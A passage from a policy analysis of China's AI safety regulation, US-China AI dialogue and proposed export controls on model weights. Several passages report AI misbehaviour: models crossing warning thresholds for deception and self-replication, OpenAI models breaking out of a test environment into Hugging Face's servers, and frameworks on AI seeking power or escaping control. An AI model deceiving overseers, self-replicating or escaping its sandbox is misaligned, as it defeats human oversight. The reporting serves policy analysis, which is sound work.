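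The strongest statement of this concern is Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi*'s main readers are party officials, so the passage is harder to dismiss as a show for foreigners.

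Still, the passage is short, and jacquesthibs reports some reasons for caution. Some people may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Qing does not call for slowing down.

Qing's proposals are much milder than the warning. They include better tools for detecting risks, red lines, which the essay doesn't specify, and freedom for each country to regulate in its own way. International cooperation would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing argues that trust between the major powers has fallen so far that joint risk assessment and control of military AI have stalled. Starting with easier subjects is a defensible way to rebuild trust, but none of the joint projects Qing suggests would reduce the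 danger of AI escaping human control.

### Official guidance on runaway AI

Chinese regulators described runaway AI well before Xi did. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, traces the idea to a safety framework published two years earlier under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework does not rule out that a future AI could obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

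The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, adds that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also includes "preventing loss of control" among its principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

The framework is clearly about AI escaping human control, not censorship. But it is guidance, and a company that ignores it breaks no law.

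The guidelines on AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration and other departments issued in May 2026 come closer to meeting both. They tell developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by agents, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final say over an agent's decisions to the user. These measures would take engineering work, and they address the kind of failure that happened at OpenAI. The amount of work will depend in practice on how regulators check, since a company could claim to have improved its controls after doing very little.

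Outside checks are optional for now. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments and anticipate that outside researchers will test open models. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

### What companies must test before a launch

China's rules on generative AI do burden companies. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the safety of any chatbot that could influence public opinion and register it with the Cyberspace Administration if they want to offer it to the Chinese public. In practice, registration works like a licence, and approval can take months. The authorities also enforce the rules. Tse wrote in 2025 that they had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products that did not comply.

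A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out what the companies have to test. It lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, religion, sex, age |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets |
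| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Harm to health, invasion of privacy |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Serious factual errors |

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 questions from it and checks that at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse 95 per cent of them. To stop companies from passing with models that refuse everything, the standard also requires at least 500 harmless questions, of which the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

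None of the 31 risks concerns a model that deceives its operators, copies itself or breaks out of a test environment. A recipe for a biological weapon would presumably fail as illegal or harmful content, but the test only shows whether the model refuses to write it, not whether the model has the knowledge. That knowledge matters more once other people have the weights and can train the refusals away. The rules also apply only to services for the public in China, so a company that just publishes weights does not have to register.

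This is consistent with Graylin's account, in which regulators focus mainly on information and content. He also found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. The registration system therefore places a considerable burden on companies but provides almost no evidence of whether Beijing fears loss of control.

It does show that Beijing can regulate without stopping development. Loke points out in the same set of reports that the State Council had told regulators to regulate lightly, with timely and narrow prohibitions. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 were both released under this system.

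### Emergency plans and the promised AI law

China has taken some steps toward the emergency response systems Xi called for. Its national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, as Tse noted, but the first technical guidance on AI emergencies was mainly about harmful output. Sheehan warns people who work on AI safety against reading too much into terms like "emergency response", which can sound like preparation for an AI that escapes. A plan for loss of control would have to settle other questions, such as who can order a company to shut down a system, how quickly the company must comply, and what happens if copies are running elsewhere.

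China has promised a broader AI law but has not passed one. The State Council included a draft in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but dropped it from the 2025 plan. China did amend its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to add an article on AI that calls in general terms for better risk monitoring and safety supervision. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation, The Straits Times reported. On 3 November the planning commission said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng.

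An AI law would be evidence of concern about loss of control if it required tests of the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release and allowed the release to be stopped if they failed. Faster legislation would not by itself show that concern, because the law could deal mainly with data, copyright and liability.

### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge similar to the one Western companies had made in Seoul. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data, and be more open about what their models can do. They left out the most demanding promise in the Seoul pledge, to withhold a model whose risks were too high, so a company can keep the Chinese pledge and still release a model that did badly in its tests.

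In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, and Concordia AI proposed a way to fill that gap. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework has "yellow lines", which give early warning of a danger, and "red lines", which mark an intolerable one. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

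The laboratory then applied the scheme to recent Chinese and American models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication, and most did for their ability to persuade people. The researchers could not rule out that most models were above the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons.

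This is the clearest Chinese work on loss of control, and a regulator could adopt it now, but no developer has to follow it. In a report included by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to give it access to a model before release, or that its results affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also builds frontier models, so it would be testing its competitors' models.

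### What Chinese companies publish about their tests

The main Chinese developers publish some safety tests, but mostly of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

- **DeepSeek** included a safety assessment when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model in September 2025. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with an added filter. People who download the weights can leave out the filter. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that DeepSeek also tests privately for self-replication and skill at cyberattacks, but it had not published the results.
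- **Moonshot** reported on attacks against its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, including requests about chemical and biological weapons. The model usually refused plain requests but did much worse when the attacker worked up to the request over several messages.
- **Alibaba** released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, a family of models that sort prompts and answers into safe, unsafe and controversial. It is useful for filtering content, but it doesn't measure what Alibaba's main models could help someone do.
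- **Z.AI**, or Zhipu, has done the most of the four to set out how a developer should manage severe risks, through the Seoul pledge and its staff's work with Concordia AI on open-weight models.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has graded some of these companies. Its July 2025 index found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. In the December 2025 edition, Z.AI and DeepSeek each got a D overall, as did the American companies Meta and xAI, while Alibaba got a D-minus. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C-plus. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than humans.

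The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, which is unfair to a company like DeepSeek if it tests in private. But foreign governments can't rely on tests they have never seen either. The grades are also a year old, though Graylin's more recent conversations suggest that attitudes had not changed much by July 2026. He found that loss of control was still largely absent from the priorities of Chinese laboratories, although some safety institutes were paying more attention to it.

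Moonshot opened an internal investigation into its safeguards after security researchers got two of its Kimi models to give detailed instructions for making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations (Știrile ProTV's *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice*). But people were already using the models by then, and Moonshot can't fix copies of the weights that others have downloaded.

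### Are Chinese developers starting to worry?

In *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, Tse said that Chinese developers were less interested than American ones in an intelligence explosion and more interested in practical applications. Graylin heard something similar in 2026 from the laboratories he visited, which define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI smart enough to do human work and consider it one long-term goal among several. If developers expect only a very useful tool, it makes sense that they see safety mainly as following the rules.

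Some Chinese companies have started to talk about AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a leading Chinese company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Zhipu may mean something much more limited. If it doesn't, it is working towards the self-improving AI that Xue Lan, a government adviser, wants humanity to avoid, and the way regulators respond would be better evidence of their priorities than another speech.

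Triolo is more hopeful than Graylin about China's safety researchers. He says Shanghai builds the tools for testing models, while institutes in Beijing work out which dangers to test for. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan to test models and agents continuously during development. Zeng Yi's institute has tests that cover catastrophic and even existential risks.

The two accounts are compatible because Triolo mostly describes researchers, while Graylin mostly describes companies and regulators. China has people who could work with foreign testing institutes as equals, but they can't make a company wait for their results.

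### Real concern, positioning or both

Beijing's tone on AI safety changed as Chinese models neared the frontier, but the timing doesn't show whether its concern is sincere. The government may have worried more because its own models were becoming dangerous, or it may have talked more about safety because it had more to sell and more foreign customers to reassure.

Some of Beijing's fear is certainly real, but it is partly fear of American AI. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A minister can believe that and still see no reason to restrict Chinese developers, and he might even want them to move faster so that China has equally capable tools for defence.

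Beijing's concern could be sincere despite the lack of demanding rules. The United States has no federal law requiring developers to report safety incidents, yet few people would conclude that no American official is worried. Governments often fear a technology and still put competition first. Chinese officials may also be waiting for better tests.

In one respect, however, Beijing has less of an excuse than Washington, because it already makes companies test their chatbots and wait for approval, and it has a laboratory that can test for self-replication and deception. Regulators could add a sixth group of risks to the existing standard without waiting for an AI law. They would then have to extend the requirement to companies that publish weights without running a service in China.

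China's scientists and some of its officials are probably genuinely concerned about loss of control, and that concern has reached Xi's speeches and the party's journal. It is not yet strong enough to delay a Chinese company's product. In an international body, China could for now more credibly help develop tests than promise that its companies will act on the results. In Shanghai, Graylin heard unprompted support for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the IAEA. Chinese officials could show they are serious by applying such a standard at home first.

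## Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither government has agreed to limit what its companies build, and as of early December neither appears to have published any rules for the warnings. The two governments can therefore reach agreements on AI, but they have attempted only the easier tasks of a safety body.

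### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans objected to China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Both governments described the meeting as constructive, but it produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two countries held no second round under President Biden.

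Biden and Xi made the only specific promise of that period in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, so the commitment was new only for China. It required little of either country, since neither is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can inspect the other's command system.

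Little more happened until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a dialogue between the two governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", partly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That aim is hard to reconcile with publishing weights, and Bessent seems to be aware of this. He told Axios before the September talks that he expected them to cover both open- and closed-weight models, according to ifeng.

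Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September. They are their countries' chief trade negotiators, and Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the AI dialogue is part of the same consultation mechanism as the trade talks. The dialogue therefore has senior officials who meet often and can reach their presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could hold it up, and neither man runs an institute that tests models.

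The Americans made most of the known proposals. Bessent suggested the incident line and wanted a shared understanding of the main dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents and non-state groups seeking biological weapons, according to the South Korean agency Newspim.

Trump was less ambitious. Before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump wrote that super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Xi told him on 24 September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi also wanted them to prevent misuse together and keep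 AI under human control. His remark about guarding against each other was probably aimed partly at American export controls.

### The two versions of the September agreement

The White House published its text as part of a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the main sentences of both.

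| Matter | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials still say "AI". The difference in terms may be harmless, since the Trump administration generally uses SI for the whole technology. But the fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted, applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them, so an American official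 who didn't want to report a failure in an ordinary chatbot could argue that the chatbot wasn't SI.

The gaps that both texts share are more serious. The Greek site InfoCom pointed out in September that the White House had given no starting date for the channel and had not explained which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. On 17 November it was still unclear who would staff it and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). To make the channel useful, the two governments would have to settle at least these questions:

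1. What counts as an incident? Bessent has said that the notices would cover national security events, World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, reported. An AI-run attack on a power grid would clearly qualify. It's less clear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing in July when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers, because the victim was not Chinese.

2. Who answers? China and the United States already have military hotlines, and they have failed when they were needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

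3. What must the sender share? If a model has found a security hole in widely used software, a detailed warning tells a rival how to exploit it. A vague one might be no use to the people who have to fix it.

4. Who reports on models that people run themselves? If a criminal in a third country misuses a downloaded Chinese model, neither the developer nor Beijing may ever hear of it. The duty to report would have to fall on whichever government detected the misuse, even though the model came from the other country.

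The last question matters most for open weights. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a warning about one can only help potential victims protect themselves, which makes it more important to warn them quickly.

### The session due in November

China's Commerce Ministry said that the next session would take place before the end of November. Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and said that the two teams had been working out the agenda and the list of participants. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or reported any outcome.

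Chinese officials were still reporting on other meetings with the Americans. A farm-trade working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry announced it the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The AI session may have been delayed, the two sides may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted their contacts in Shenzhen the week before as the session. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. In the same speech, he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would be the first real step toward shared test methods, but there is no public sign that it has happened.

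Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The meeting would be an obvious occasion to publish rules for the channel, but the timing is awkward. The two governments are arguing about new Chinese business regulations and rare earth supplies, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia.

### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

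At the APEC summit on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people have to watch. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. According to China's account of their meeting, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

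The same day, Fox News reported that Trump said he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two statements don't have to conflict, because Trump may dislike rules written by international organisations but accept national ones, or a bargain he makes with Xi himself. If so, a deal between the two governments is more likely than American membership of a large body.

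The next day, Bessent said on television that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. This sounds broader than the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence of a commitment. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and the Chinese account mentions human control of AI without naming any limit on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole campaign once and leave thousands of individual strikes to software, or would have to approve each one.

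### Chips and the American lead

China wants the United States to give up its chip controls more than any other policy. The best AI chip that Chinese companies can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and they need a licence for it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, by restricting the renting of computing power in data centres outside China. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, had asked governments to avoid this kind of timing. Mint reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, also oversees some of the policy that Chinese negotiators resent most.

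So far the two sides have kept AI safety separate from export controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the September discussion of AI did not touch on export controls, according to World Journal. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, had recommended this separation in May because it might create a better atmosphere. It is a sensible way to start, because both countries benefit from warning each other about a runaway agent whatever happens to chip sales. If every safety measure had to wait for a deal on chips, the two sides might never adopt any.

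Keeping chip controls separate from the talks will be much harder if the talks ever turn to limits on training. A Chinese negotiator would then have to ask whether the controls would end when the limit began, because otherwise China would be accepting a second restriction. Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange, but China may not much want the chips that Washington is most willing to sell. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips. More advanced chips would be more tempting, but selling them would reduce the American lead.

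The administration treats that lead as a safety measure in itself. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November Bessent called American laboratories "our shield against SI", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reported. A lead does offer some protection, because a laboratory with a better model can find and fix security holes before an attacker with a worse one exploits them. But a lead over China does not stop an American model from escaping its own developer's control, as happened in the July incident at OpenAI.

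Wanting to stay ahead also rules out an American pause that China doesn't join, but not a limit that stops both countries. Such a limit would leave the United States in front, provided each country could check that the other was complying. Newspim notes that people who oppose slowing down usually argue that China would not slow down either, and that this argument gets weaker if Beijing starts to agree on common dangers and keep its promises about them. The September agreement falls far short of this, as Newspim also says.

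### What Cold War rivals managed to agree

The usual reply to pessimists is that the United States and the Soviet Union made arms-control agreements while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. The two countries set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed that August to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so a large lead doesn't prevent every agreement.

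The closest precedent for the AI channel is a US-Soviet agreement from 1971. Each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of some missile launches. Neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors, but the agreement did specify which kinds of event required a message. The AI agreement doesn't yet specify such events, though there is no technical reason why it couldn't.

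Limits on the weapons themselves were harder to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers and each side could count the other's silos by satellite. Neither condition holds for AI, because China has less computing power than the United States and satellites can't show what a data centre is training. The Biological Weapons Convention, which also opened for signature in 1972, shows the risk of an agreement that nobody can check. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

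China's own record is less encouraging. It denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud by countries that already had the bomb, and tested its own first bomb the following year. In talks with Washington on AI, though, China would be one of the two countries writing the terms.

### Is Washington the main obstacle?

Washington is currently the main obstacle to a global body with real authority. Trump has publicly rejected the idea, and his government voted against even a UN scientific panel that can't prescribe policy. Chinese officials say the opposite. Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson answered that the UN should remain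 the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

In the bilateral talks, however, the Americans have been more specific. They proposed the incident line and named the dangers they wanted to discuss, and Bessent raised testing before release. The published Chinese statements mostly repeat general phrases about misuse, human control and AI for good. Beijing is also not asking for restraint that Washington refuses. In September its Foreign Ministry rejected calls from American AI companies for slower development and warned against spreading panic. Trump was roughly right that he and Xi agreed on whether to slow down.

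American opposition also lets Beijing praise global rules without deciding whether it would let foreigners test its companies' models, because Washington will block the rules first. If a future American government changed its mind, China would have to decide, and its record with inspections suggests that it would accept some and refuse others. The claim that American policy has to change first is probably correct for a global body, but China might not accept binding limits even then.

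A written list of the incidents each government will report would be a fairer test of both. It would not require inspectors, a change to chip policy or a slowdown in research. If one side drafted such a list and the other rejected every version, outsiders would have much better evidence of which side was blocking agreement than speeches provide.

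## China's policy on open-weight models

China encourages its AI companies to publish model weights, but in October 2026 it proposed export controls that would cover the weights of its most capable models. Companies could still publish those weights under an automatic licence. Little will change as long as officials grant that licence promptly. If they stop, other countries will keep the Chinese models they already have but may not get the next ones.

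### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Most of the leading Chinese developers began publishing weights when they were well behind the Americans and few foreigners had heard of them. ChinaTalk describes them as fast followers that gave up revenue in exchange for trust, users around the world and a recognisable brand. A foreign customer that wouldn't send its data to an unknown start-up could still try the start-up's model on its own machines. A follower also loses less by publishing, because the leaders already know most of what they could learn from its weights.

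The chip shortage is another reason to publish weights. Serving a popular model takes chips that a company also needs to train its next one, and Webster points out that Chinese companies struggle to do both with the supply they have. Publishing the weights passes much of the cost of running a model to users and outside cloud companies. The shortage may get worse because, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, new American rules restrict Chinese companies from buying advanced Nvidia and AMD chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

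Open releases also help start-ups find investors and engineers, as the attention DeepSeek received in early 2025 showed. DeepSeek reportedly raised 15 billion dollars from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026), but by then it had much more than open releases to show investors.

Some companies publish models because they have something else to sell. Alibaba rents out computing power, so a free Qwen model can bring it cloud customers. In late November, state-owned China Telecom presented Xing4.1-Preview, an open-weight model that it pre-trained on 8,192 Huawei chips (unwire.hk, *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆*, 2026). The model is good publicity for Huawei at a time when Chinese companies can't easily buy Nvidia's best chips.

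Some of these reasons for releasing open weights will not last. A company that has caught up has more secrets to lose, and it can charge for access because customers now know its name. The chip shortage and the wish to sell cloud services still favor open release, so the companies with the most chips will probably close their best models first. Alibaba, which has a very large cloud business, has already gone back and forth between open and closed releases.

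The Chinese state benefits from these open-weight releases without paying for them. Webster thinks DeepSeek's success showed that China's lag was smaller than people abroad had assumed, and probably smaller than many officials in Beijing had assumed too. Products and workflows in many countries have since adopted Alibaba's Qwen models, and their users may come to think better of China or buy from its cloud companies. Cheap open models also undercut American developers' prices, which is a way to retaliate for US restrictions on China's access to chips.

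### What Xi said about open source

In his Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China would keep publishing model weights regardless of the risks.

Webster thinks they read too much into one line. The line came under the first of four points in the speech, and the second point was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, when he called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing both equally. Sheehan also considers the line old policy, and his caution about the word "control" applies to Xi's second point.

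The speech therefore leaves unclear whether a developer may publish a model that is good at breaking into computers. Officials could quote Xi's first point to allow the release or his second to stop it.

Webster concludes that officials can't have considered DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because the government could have stopped their release by legal or other means. This is probably right, but it assumes that somebody in the government had a good idea of the models' capabilities before they came out. China's mandatory tests would not have shown what they could do.

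### From the summer meetings to a draft

When Xi spoke, the Commerce Ministry was already talking to Chinese AI companies about limiting overseas access to their top models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, describes meetings over the previous month with firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials from the planning commission also attended.

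Reuters relied on three people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the limits under discussion covered the most advanced closed models as well as more open ones, and might apply only to future releases. One said officials had also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

According to two of the sources, the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security holes, and about the US government using it against China. Keeping Chinese models in the country would not stop Mythos, but it might keep comparable Chinese tools away from other attackers, or just protect an asset that officials had come to see as strategic.

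The October draft was milder than the summer talks suggested. It put almost no limits on selling access to closed models and offered an easy route for open releases. Companies seem to have influenced it. The ministries had been working on the revision since the first half of the year and had consulted researchers and industry, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, that the controls on some AI items had changed after the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

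### What Announcement 48 covers

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48 on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to the national catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The catalogue has often protected industries in which China leads. In the notes to its translation, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China is confident that it leads the world in them. Beijing has also used the catalogue in disputes. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

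The draft contains 14 bans and 26 licence requirements. Six of the bans and 17 of the licence requirements concern AI, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, and the others cover solar power and biomedicine. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an international law firm, groups the AI bans under four headings:

- AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.
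- Large models trained on China's "core data".
- High-performance agents for the same sensitive systems.
- Very accurate detectors of faked content, if they serve to protect Chinese data that crosses the border.

The licence requirements cover frontier models, models trained on "important data", advanced agents, tools for finding security holes, chip design, and the software that connects clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. They also cover translation systems for China's minority languages, which ChinaTalk described as surprising.

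The ban on malicious-code technology looks most like a safety rule. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, says the abilities it covers include self-replication and escaping from a sandbox (a sealed test environment). These are close to the abilities that worry people concerned about losing control of AI, and the ban would place some burden on companies. But a company could still build and use a system with these abilities inside China.

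It is also unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that is very good at writing malicious code. If it did, the developer couldn't get an automatic licence to publish the model, because those licences are only for restricted technologies. This could be the most important question in the draft for open weights.

### The three tests for a frontier model

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests. Core technology means the weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), the source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

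The first test is whether a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute. In late October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached that threshold. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk.

The second test is a size of at least two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk counts four recent Chinese models above that threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan have models near or above one trillion parameters, and their next ones could well reach two trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with between 5 and 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

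The third test is whether the model ranks in the global top ten at the time of export. Its result is the hardest to predict, because the draft doesn't name a ranking organisation and a high place on one measure may be enough. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, training efficiency and safety.

The usage measure could cover quite modest models. When Colville wrote in October, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Chinese state media often cite OpenRouter's list as evidence of a model's popularity abroad, so officials might well accept it. Skill rankings could also cover modest models. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview has only 285 billion parameters, about a seventh of the size threshold, but in November it tied for third place for agent tasks on the Chinese leaderboard SuperCLUE.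 It would meet the test if regulators treated that as a global ranking.

The safety measure is odder still, because a developer could need a licence for a model that was among the ten *safest* in the world. That makes sense as a way to protect valuable Chinese technology, but little sense as a way to stop dangerous models.

A ranking is a poor measure of danger. A top-ten list would include ten models whether none of them could help someone build a weapon or the best fifty all could. But officials wouldn't have to keep revising a cutoff based on rank as models improved, as they would with a fixed number.

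### A worked example

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba unveils largest AI model Qwen3.8-Max as competition intensifies*. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, somewhat more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, then gives:

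6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's compute is less than a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold, so it doesn't meet the compute test. It does meet the parameter test, because it has 2.4 trillion parameters and the threshold is two trillion. Meeting one test is enough, so Alibaba would need a licence to export a model like this for the first time.

To reach the compute threshold with the same design, Alibaba would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. Getting under the size threshold would be much easier. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters and the same 95 billion active ones would take the same compute to train on the same data and would meet neither threshold.

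The rank test would probably cover that smaller version if it performed as well. At its launch in August, Qwen3.8-Max ranked second worldwide on Arena.AI's leaderboard for models that analyse images. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also below both numerical thresholds, so a model like it would need a licence only if it ranked high enough.

### The tests based on training data

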